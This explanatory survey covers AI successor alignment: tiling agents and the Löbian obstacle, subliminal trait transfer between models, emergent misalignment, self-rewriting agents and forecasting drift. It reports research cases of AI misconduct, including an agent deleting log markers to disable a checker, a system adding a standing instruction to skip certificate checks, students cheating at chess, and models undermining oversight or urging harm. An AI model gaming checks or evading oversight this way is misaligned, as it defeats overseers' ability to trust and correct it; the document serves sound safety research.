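A designer can make stronger mathematical assumptions. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) programmed a principle of the form "if this is provable, then it is true" into HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite number so big that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove that it exists. The principle works because this assumption makes the trusting system stronger than the trusted one, as with systems B and A. A version with an infinite hierarchy of such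 assumptions goes further, but its user has to accept them all without proof.

An agent might instead trust its successors without proof that the trust is justified. Demski and Garrabrant note that such agents tend to be consistent but unreliable, because they can put off a task forever. Suppose each generation wants a button to be pressed eventually and trusts the next generation to make sure it happens. Each generation then leaves the job to the next, and none of them ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

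Löb's theorem can sometimes help agents trust each other. In the toy model of *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, each agent in a line can quit, continue or "explode". If a proof that the later agents will behave well would make them behave well, such a proof exists by Löb's theorem. However, this trust breaks down if an agent has to consider exploding before it has correctly worked out what continuing would lead to.

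Other results apply only to simple agents or orderly worlds. MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes a proof by Soares that certain agents can tile in worlds with a particular causal structure, where they can prove some basic facts about their surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant write that the results up to 2019 cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as accepting any option above a threshold instead of looking for the best one.

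### Using probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities, so an agent that thinks its successor's conclusions are very probably true might avoid the obstacle. He did not show that such an agent would approve successors like itself, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched proofs that some such agents would.

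Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at the start. If its rewards depend only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, this agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour without the rewrite. This proof is easy, but it avoids the real problem of whether an agent can trust its later decisions, because this agent makes all its decisions at the start.

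In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is a chance p that its other choice is green, then pressing green is worth 10p dollars in expectation and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p). It will therefore press red whenever p is below one third, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would rewrite itself to ensure that its other choice was green. The theorem has to assume that the agent never faces situations like this.

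Under five assumptions, Demski and colleagues show that this agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. The agent knows only that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, not what they will be, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle. But the assumptions are strong. Each modification can change only one response and cannot set off further modifications. The agent must also know how good a later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle.

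A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to make mistakes about the value of its later choices. If its error is at most ε, no self-modification can look better than the best alternative by more than ε. An agent with an error of 0.1 might still expect to gain 0.1 by modifying itself, and do so. To rule this out, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every response that it could modify, and the follow-up does not guarantee this.

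Agents with limited computing power also need a way to be uncertain about mathematics. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one called logical induction. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi, before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves the probabilities as it computes more. Its probabilities can be somewhat inconsistent, as long as no bookmaker with limited computing power can win unlimited money from it. It can also form reasonable beliefs about its own later beliefs, which a tiling agent needs to do.

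Logical induction does not fit well with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation by then. At any moment, it has also assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of the statements themselves. The agent therefore cannot directly weigh the different belief states it might be in. Demski and colleagues suggest repairs, which they expect to lead to better theorems, but they call even those future results "woefully unrealistic".

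### Checking every change

Another approach uses proofs without requiring blanket trust. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that can modify themselves only after a small mechanical checker accepts a proof that the change obeys a stated policy. A person, a search program or a language model proposes the change and supplies the proof. Nobody has to trust the proposer, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

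In Amin's main example, the program is an interpreter, which runs other programs and can change how it runs them. Under the policy, a change may give a meaning to expressions that had none but must not alter any existing result. The gate accepted a change that makes a number at the start of an expression mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result. The program can also change the policy, but only through another gate one level up.

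This guarantee can survive any number of changes, because each change comes with its own proof and the proof checker stays the same. In return, the system cannot replace the checker with a better one. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, favours a similar compromise for AI in general, keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed while still allowing the AI to become very powerful. The commenter thinks the Löbian obstacle matters for AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but that research with a more modest goal could avoid much of the difficulty. Nobody knows how capable a system with a fixed part could become.

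### Do these results matter for trained networks?

Today's language models do not look for a proof before they act, and the companies that release them rely mostly on tests. The Löbian obstacle may therefore concern machines that nobody is building. Fallenstein and Soares also think that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They defend proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor available at the time, and hope that studying it will lead to insights for more realistic agents.

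The Löbian obstacle does not stop anyone from building a successor, as the objection says. A company can train, test and release a model without proving anything about it, and an AI system could do the same. But whoever approves the successor still needs a reason to expect that the decisions it has not yet made will be acceptable. Alignment Forum's *Successor alignment* defines the problem, without mentioning proofs, as AI systems having to build more capable successors that are aligned with themselves. People face the same problem when they decide whether to trust an AI system, and Demski and colleagues consider that case perhaps even more important.

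The more times a system will be changed, the stronger the evidence a designer needs that it will keep its goals. A system that rewrote itself a million times would need a failure rate of about one in a hundred million per rewrite to have a 99% chance of avoiding any failure. Testing can hardly establish a rate that low, so proof would be very valuable in that case. A company that releases a few models a year, and can withdraw a bad one, can manage with much weaker evidence.

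The reply to the objection shows that the question remains, but not that tiling theorems will answer it. Demski and colleagues say the theorems have a long way to go before they yield much practical advice. An agent that reasons with probabilities also needs some independent check on its judgement. If a model's judgement has a blind spot, the model may give its successor a 99% chance of being safe for the same bad reason each time.

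### What people can prove about a neural network

Researchers can prove some properties of trained networks, but these are far simpler than keeping a goal. A verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) can check whole ranges of inputs instead of testing them one at a time. For example, a unit might receive two numbers, x and y, and output 2x − y, or 0 if that is negative. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8 for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

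Ranges become less informative as the verifier moves through the layers of a network. Suppose two units both output x, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges has to allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, the ranges can grow too wide to prove anything useful. Exact methods avoid this by considering each unit's on and off cases separately, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

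In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues avoided most of these combinations with a program called Reluplex. They used it on experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 such units. For example, they proved that one network would advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Later verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove narrow properties, such as that tiny changes to one particular picture cannot change its label. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

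Besides handling the network's size, a verifier needs an exact statement of the property to be proved, in terms of the network's inputs and outputs or its inner workings. "Close" and "approaching from the left" can be written as ranges of numbers, but nobody knows how to write "has the same goals as its maker" that exactly for a language model.

Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a network. Developers could prove that a training program uses only the files on an approved list, and a gate like Amin's could preserve that property while AI systems rewrote the program. But the new model's values would still depend on what it learned from those files.

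## What do models pass on to the models they help to train?

Researchers cannot yet prove what a new model will learn from its training data, but they can train one and test it. In 2025, Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from another model's text even when the text has no visible connection to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. It matters for successors because AI systems already write training data for later models, and deleting the objectionable parts may not make those data safe.

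### The owl experiment

The main experiment uses a "teacher" model and a "student" model made from the same base model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated it with freely available models. The procedure is as follows:

1. The researchers give the teacher a standing instruction to love owls.
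2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They train the student on the remaining replies (10,000 in the repeat), without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In the original experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one student model trained on numbers from a teacher model instructed to love owls, and a second student trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction. The first student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the second, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

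Harmful traits spread the same way. Cloud's team took number lists from a teacher that gave malicious answers and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A student trained on the filtered lists proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The team also found subliminal learning when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

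In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers identifies the trait behind them no better than chance. Van der Weijden and colleagues got a similar result with a statistical classifier, which scored 0.53 at distinguishing the two teachers' numbers, where guessing would score 0.5.

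*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an automatic search that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from the training data, even when students trained on those data do not acquire the teacher's trait. Developers might use such a search to screen training data, though a short instruction is probably easier to find than a trait that a model acquired by accident.

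### Why matching numbers can transfer a love of owls

Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have only two weights, a and b, and all four weights start at 0. Each model's answer to a number task is a + b, and the strength of its preference for owls is a. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 1, which also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. The student is then trained only to give the same number answer. Both weights affect that answer equally, so training raises them equally until each is 0.5. The student's preference for owls is now half as strong as the teacher's, although its training never mentioned owls.

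If a student's number answer is instead b − a, training raises b to 0.5 and lowers a to −0.5 to reach 1, so this student ends up disliking owls. In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on the values of the others, so two networks with different starting weights can need quite different changes to produce the same answer.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem along these lines. For a student that minimises squared error, the reasoning is short. Let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. A student that takes one small training step to match them moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

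Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is a square and cannot be negative. Whatever the data are about, the student's step never points away from the teacher's.

The theorem does not show that the overlap is large, and it covers only one small step, while real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The teacher learned to read digits with ten of its outputs. The student trained only to match three other outputs, on images of random noise. The student still learned to read digits, with an average accuracy of 55% over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

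On 78% of steps, training also pushed the student very slightly toward reading digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that a tiny but persistent push causes the effect in their network. But their remedy requires measuring the unwanted trait during training, so it cannot remove a trait that nobody has thought to measure.

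### How far the effect depends on the set-up

Cloud's team found no transfer between models with different bases, such as GPT-4.1 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Later experiments suggest that transfer is much stronger when models share a starting point, but can occur when they don't. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models that differed in starting weights, order of training data, or both. They counted the runs in which a student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of every control student. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs met this standard, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those runs. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% met it, with a median gain of under one point, although the largest was 61.

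A developer who trains a new base model for each generation should therefore see much less subliminal learning than one who keeps retraining the same base. This protection is useful but incomplete, because large gains still occur occasionally.

The strength of the effect also varies, and nobody has fully explained why. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, a Qwen student gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the French model Ministral. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured.

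Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights fixed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model named wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50% of the time when the test included the standing instruction used in training, but only 13% of the time without it.

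Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that LoRA itself is not the cause. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each size of add-on. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving model, the student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. But students with all their weights trained also acquired the trait when they had far more data, and Tang and colleagues found transfer with this kind of training in a small model. Engineers often prevent unwanted changes with restraints that hold a model close to its starting point, but in Feng's experiments such restraints generally strengthened the effect.

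The result from Nief and colleagues therefore offers little reassurance to a company that trains all of a model's weights on a huge amount of AI-written text. The company's model would still be less likely to pick up the trait than the laboratory student model if only a little of that text came from a teacher with the trait.

Scrambling the data is another possible defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that kept only the teacher's overall frequencies, one family of models still passed on 40–92% of the preference. Another family passed on 5–36%, so a defence that works for one model may fail for another.

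### Skills, hidden triggers and cheating

A favourite animal is a very simple trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love an animal works much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The student learns to add a similar vector. It did not pick up instructions that no single vector could imitate well. If that held generally, complicated traits would not transfer subliminally.

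Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, have since transferred more complicated ones:

- A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved its own letter counting from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%.
- Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number lists, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name or no name.
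- A third teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, against 11% for the same model before training.

The French example is the most troubling for anyone who tests successors, because a tester who never used a woman's name would find nothing wrong. However, the students always fell short of their teachers. Several of the transfers were also stronger when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word rather than from its text alone.

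### When the teacher only grades

Earlier models also influence later ones by grading them. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared this route with copying. They trained versions of Llama, a model from Meta, to give harmful answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. The harmful behaviour spread to other requests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Each version then taught a fresh copy of the original model, using either harmless questions on many topics or mathematics problems. The teachers gave harmful but coherent answers 83% of the time, and the original model did so 7% of the time. The students' rates were:

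| Teacher's role | Harmful answers after training on general questions | Harmful answers after training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Writes answers for the student to copy | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Scores the words of the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Writes answers and supplies its probabilities for every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In the second row, the student never trained on text the teacher wrote. Removing the student's own harmful answers before each update made almost no difference. In a further test, the mathematics answers came from the original data set and the teacher supplied only probabilities, but students still gave harmful answers 22% of the time. People can therefore check a training set, find nothing wrong with it, and still get a harmful model if the model guiding the training is harmful.

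An ordinary grader gives one mark to a whole answer, which carries much less information than a score for every word, so these figures probably overstate what such a grader would pass on. Training also worked in the other direction: well-behaved teachers brought harmful students back almost to the original model's level, while harmful teachers only partly corrupted good students. Askin and colleagues suggest that this difference may be due to the extensive safety training the models had before the experiment.

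A model can pass on a preference even if it only filters training data and writes none of it. Feng and colleagues also tested a method called logit-linear selection, which starts with pairs of existing answers, one rated better than the other. Researchers keep the pairs in which an instruction such as "love owls" most increases the teacher's preference for the better-rated answer. Students trained on the selected pairs can acquire the instructed preference.

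### What happens over many rounds

Nearly all of these experiments stop after one handover. In the first row of the table, students trained on general questions acquired about two thirds of the teachers' extra harmfulness (50.9 of 76.6 percentage points). If every generation passed on two thirds and nothing else affected the trait, about 13% of it would remain after five handovers. A trait that spreads only by subliminal learning might therefore fade, but if a trait also earns high scores, as skilful cheating does, training would reinforce it in every generation.

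Researchers have studied longer chains mainly to see how the quality of text changes. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline model collapse.

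When models learn from the answers of earlier models, rare answers tend to disappear first. Suppose a model gives an unusual but correct answer 1% of the time, as people do, and its successor learns from 100 of its answers. There is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 is the unusual one. A successor that only copies frequencies will then never give that answer, and neither will any later model trained the same way.

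Selection can also amplify a common trait. Suppose a model gives confident answers half the time, and a biased grader multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 1.1 in each round. After 25 rounds the odds are almost 11 to 1, so about 92% of answers are confident. Each round changes little, so a test that compares each version only with the previous one might miss the trend.

Adding fresh human data limits both problems. In this example, if a tenth of the training answers in each round come from people who are confident half the time, the share of confident answers levels off at about 68%. If half come from people, it stays near 52%. Shumailov's team also found only minor losses when they kept a tenth of the original human text in every round.

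Keeping old data also helps. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed for a simple statistical model that error grows in proportion to the number of training rounds if each round's data replace the previous round's. If the data accumulate instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value. Developers who keep their human text therefore have little reason to expect the collapse that Shumailov's team produced.

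However, training on human text can only restore what that text contains. Models learn habits such as accepting correction from overseers largely through later, specialised training. If a successor lost such a habit, training it on more web pages would not necessarily bring it back. Developers would have to repeat the specialised training or keep its original examples.

Collapse is also different from a loss of safety. In their survey of the field, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) note that a model can lose variety or skill without breaking any safety rule. Conversely, a chain of models might stay fluent while becoming more likely to help criminals, and measurements of text quality would not reveal the change.

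### Agents that rewrite their own software

The software around an agent's language model includes its instructions, its tools and a memory of past work. An agent can change this software much faster than anyone can train a new model. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that makes such changes without the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. In each round, the system picks a coding agent from an archive and has it edit its own code. It then tests the edited agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. The procedure for picking agents and managing the archive stays fixed.

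Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%, though its underlying language model did not change. The score measured ability, so it could not show whether the agents' aims had drifted. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later version, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates an agent by all its descendants. Developers could in principle track safety across a family of agents in the same way.

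In a separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the developers wanted the agent to stop falsely claiming that it had used a tool. Its software added markers to a log whenever it really used one, and a checker relied on those markers to detect false claims. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the checker, despite instructions to leave them alone. The developers could see this because the system recorded every change to the code.

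*Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 study by Shuai Shao and colleagues, looked for harm that arises without any cheating. It examined changes to four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow. One coding agent refused about 99% of harmful requests at first, but only about 54% after it had built up a memory of earlier tasks. A customer-service agent learned from its records that refunds led to good ratings, and began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for. Neither change needed an attacker. The study mostly measured drift by comparing safety before and after the changes, which does not show whether the damage would keep growing over further rounds.

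*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), another survey, describes a stronger test of inheritance by Roesner and Kohno. They tested Hyperagents, a later system in which an agent can rewrite both the agent that does the work and the procedure for making improvements. Some of the tasks they gave it used home-made security certificates, which fail the usual check of a website's identity. The system added a standing instruction to skip the check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks outside the test, even after further rounds on a clean set of problems.

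This experiment traces one flaw from its cause to later versions and shows that good data alone did not remove it. The instruction was in plain words, so a person who read it could have deleted it, but subliminal learning leaves nothing as easy to find.

### SAHOO's drift index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift in every round and stop when it became too large. They gave Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering, with up to 20 rounds of improvement for each task. Their Goal Drift Index combines four kinds of change in the model's output:

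| Kind of change | Weight |
|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.38 |
| Statistical pattern of the output | 0.29 |
| Structure and format | 0.21 |
| Choice of words | 0.12 |

If the index is a simple weighted sum, an output that changed by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on these measures, in that order, would score about 0.37. The system stops a task when the index passes 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights by comparing a small sample of results with human judgements of drift.

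The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three subjects. Quality scores rose by 18% in programming and 17% in mathematics, but by only 4% in truthfulness. The model broke the truthfulness rules 170 times, mostly by making things up, and broke none of the rules for programming or mathematics. One likely reason is that programs can be run and sums can be checked, but a model revising a factual claim may have nothing to check it against.

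The paper contradicts itself, which makes its figures hard to trust. It says that 173 of 189 tasks settled on a stable result, but gives this share as 27.5% in one place and as 91.5%, which matches the count, in another. It also gives the size of the calibration sample as both six tasks and 18.

Even with those errors corrected, the index measures changes in text rather than in goals. When a model replaces a wrong answer with the right one, the meaning of its answer changes, so the index can count improvement as drift. A model whose goals had changed could still give the same answers on all 189 tasks and score zero. The index may help detect sudden changes in behaviour, but a low score is little evidence that a system's values have stayed the same.

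### What carries over to the most advanced models

In their survey, Gong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change: improvement within a single task, changes that last into later tasks, and changes to the procedure that produces later improvements. SAHOO's rounds seem closest to the first kind, the growing memory in Shao's study is an example of the second, and Hyperagents includes the third. They also warn that similar faults in several descendants do not prove inheritance, because the descendants may all have been exposed to the same bad data.

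Pu and colleagues found that studies of revised improvement procedures focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety rules survive and people can still intervene. They recommend running the old and new procedures from the same starting point, with the same budget, and comparing the results. This would show whether the new procedure causes any drift that occurs while it is in use.

Most of the models in these experiments are much smaller than frontier models. Many of Tang's have 160 million weights, and the language models in Askin's experiments have between 7 and 14 billion. The original owl experiment, however, used GPT-4.1, a commercial model widely used in 2025. So subliminal learning is not confined to small models, but nobody has established whether it gets stronger or weaker as models get larger.

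The laboratory experiments were also unusually extreme. Researchers deliberately gave each teacher a strong trait and let it supply or guide all of the student's extra training. A company combines data from many sources, and a trait that arose by accident would probably be weaker. Company staff can also examine a successor at length, while most of these studies relied on automatic filters and AI judges. But a company's models may produce far more training data than these teachers did, and Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthened the effect.

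Almost every study measures behaviour. A student that names owls has a new habit of answering, which may or may not reflect a lasting preference. The chess student is better evidence of one, since it acted on its tendency in a setting very different from its training. But it might cheat because it aims to win, or only because cheating has become its usual response to a chess program, and these two causes would lead to different behaviour in other settings.

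A model can have faults even when the training data it produces looks clean. Of the findings, this one is the safest to generalise. According to Live Science, Cloud's team recommended that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and training data as well as behaviour. A developer could record which models wrote, selected and graded each batch of data, and could choose teacher models with a different base model from the student's. Someone would still have to notice a fault in a model, but the developer could then use the records to identify every successor it had helped to train.

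## How well do tests of one version foretell the next?

Developers usually build a new model by changing the data, training or design of one they have already tested. How well the old test results predict the new model's results depends on what the developer wants to forecast, which might be the new model's abilities, its behaviour in ordinary use, or its behaviour in rare or high-stakes situations, such as when it has a chance to disable the software that monitors it.

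### Abilities, ordinary use and rare cases

Developers have had the most success predicting abilities. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how well GPT-4, released in 2023, would guess the next fragment of text. It also predicted what share of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But on a task of judging whether a bet had been wise, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

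Predicting when an ability will arrive is harder because the pace of progress can change. If METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is right, anyone who extended the company's old trend for a year from October 2025 would have underestimated progress by about eleven months' worth at the old pace.

Developers can estimate how a finished model will behave in ordinary use by running it on typical tasks before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample this large gives a good estimate of how Astra behaves on similar tasks. But the method can't predict how a successor will behave before that successor has been trained.

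Rare behaviour is the hardest to forecast. If a model completed 54,000 test tasks without a particular kind of incident, the true rate of such incidents could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks (at 95% confidence), or about 56 per million. This limit holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones.

### A surprise from insecure code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found that a small change in training could alter a model's behaviour in ways they had not expected. They fine-tuned several models, which means they trained already trained models further, on a small dataset of 6,000 programming requests. Each request was answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

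In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and argue that AI should enslave humans. When researchers told one model that they had had enough of a husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that, after this training, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without the training, it almost never did.

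The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the problem did not appear when the same requests were answered with secure code. It also did not appear when users explicitly asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, although the answers contained the same insecure code. The model therefore seems to learn from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, as well as from the code itself.

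Betley called the discovery "a totally accidental finding". Before publishing it, his team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results were, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. These ratings are weaker evidence than forecasts recorded in advance, but they suggest that few specialists would have predicted the results from the training data.

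Developers could run into the same problem by accident if a model learns to cheat on badly designed tests. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also cooperated with malicious actors and tried to undermine oversight. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time and became more misaligned in unrelated scenarios. In one of these, a trading assistant could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

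Jose and Stastny then tried to prevent this by changing what the models believed about cheating. Before the coding tasks, they trained the models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described such cheating as a helpful way for developers to find faults. In later tests, the models expressed this view when asked, applied it to related problems and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, they had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. The tests of belief could therefore have led a developer to expect, wrongly, that learning to cheat would do little wider harm.

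### Do good scores now mean good behaviour later?

Two studies give little support for the idea that a well-behaved model resists bad training better than a badly behaved one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models trained on insecure code. Only two became misaligned consistently, but models that started with better alignment scores tended to get worse by more (a correlation of −0.60), which may be partly because high scorers have further to fall. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that had learned from different selections of text about AI. Some were much less misaligned than others at the start, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

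Models also react very differently to the same data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. They scored each change as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, a model that deceived people in 50% of its answers before training and 70% afterwards would score 0.4, because the rate rose 20 points out of a possible 50. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Size had no clear effect, whereas in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* larger models were more susceptible. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, and their fine-tuning method may have altered too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture to change its behaviour much.

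Domingues and colleagues also found that one overall score can hide differences between models. They took pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on eight questions from Betley's study. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. A new version may therefore be more deceptive than the old one even if their overall scores are the same.

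A model can also keep a fault that standard tests no longer detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when told to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 2.1% and 31.2%. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not reliably remove the problem.

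A small amount of bad data in a successor's training could leave a fault that only appears when a prompt resembles that data. Testers who know where the data came from can look for such prompts.

### Forecasting from the training data

If tests of the old model are a poor guide to the new one, the new training data may be a better guide. Researchers can examine that data using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. They find a direction by comparing the model's activity when it shows the trait with its activity when it shows the opposite. They can then check whether a training example would push the model in that direction. If an example has a value of 3 along the flattery direction and the model's own answer has a value of 1, training on the example will probably make the model more flattering. The textbook *Reinforcement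 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this method can identify harmful examples that ordinary content filters miss.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that persona vectors last through training. Vectors taken from early in the training of OLMo-3-7B could still change the finished model's behaviour. This helps with forecasts within one training run, but it does not show that a vector would work in a successor trained from scratch.

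Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity to predict which questions it would answer badly after fine-tuning. Activity recorded before fine-tuning accounted for 20–50% of the variation in scores between questions. However, they had to fit their formula to some of the fine-tuned model's scores before it could predict the rest, which a developer could not do for a model it had not trained yet.

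Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, estimated the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given fault, such as sycophancy. Their method did not require training the new model first. They developed it on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, with datasets they had not used in development.

Leading AI models did poorly when simply shown part of the data and asked for a forecast. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448, which is slightly worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the job into parts:

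1. An AI agent searches the dataset for harmful patterns and writes a report.
2. A model uses the report to rate how strongly the data encourage the fault in question, and how broadly they encourage bad behaviour.
3. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it.

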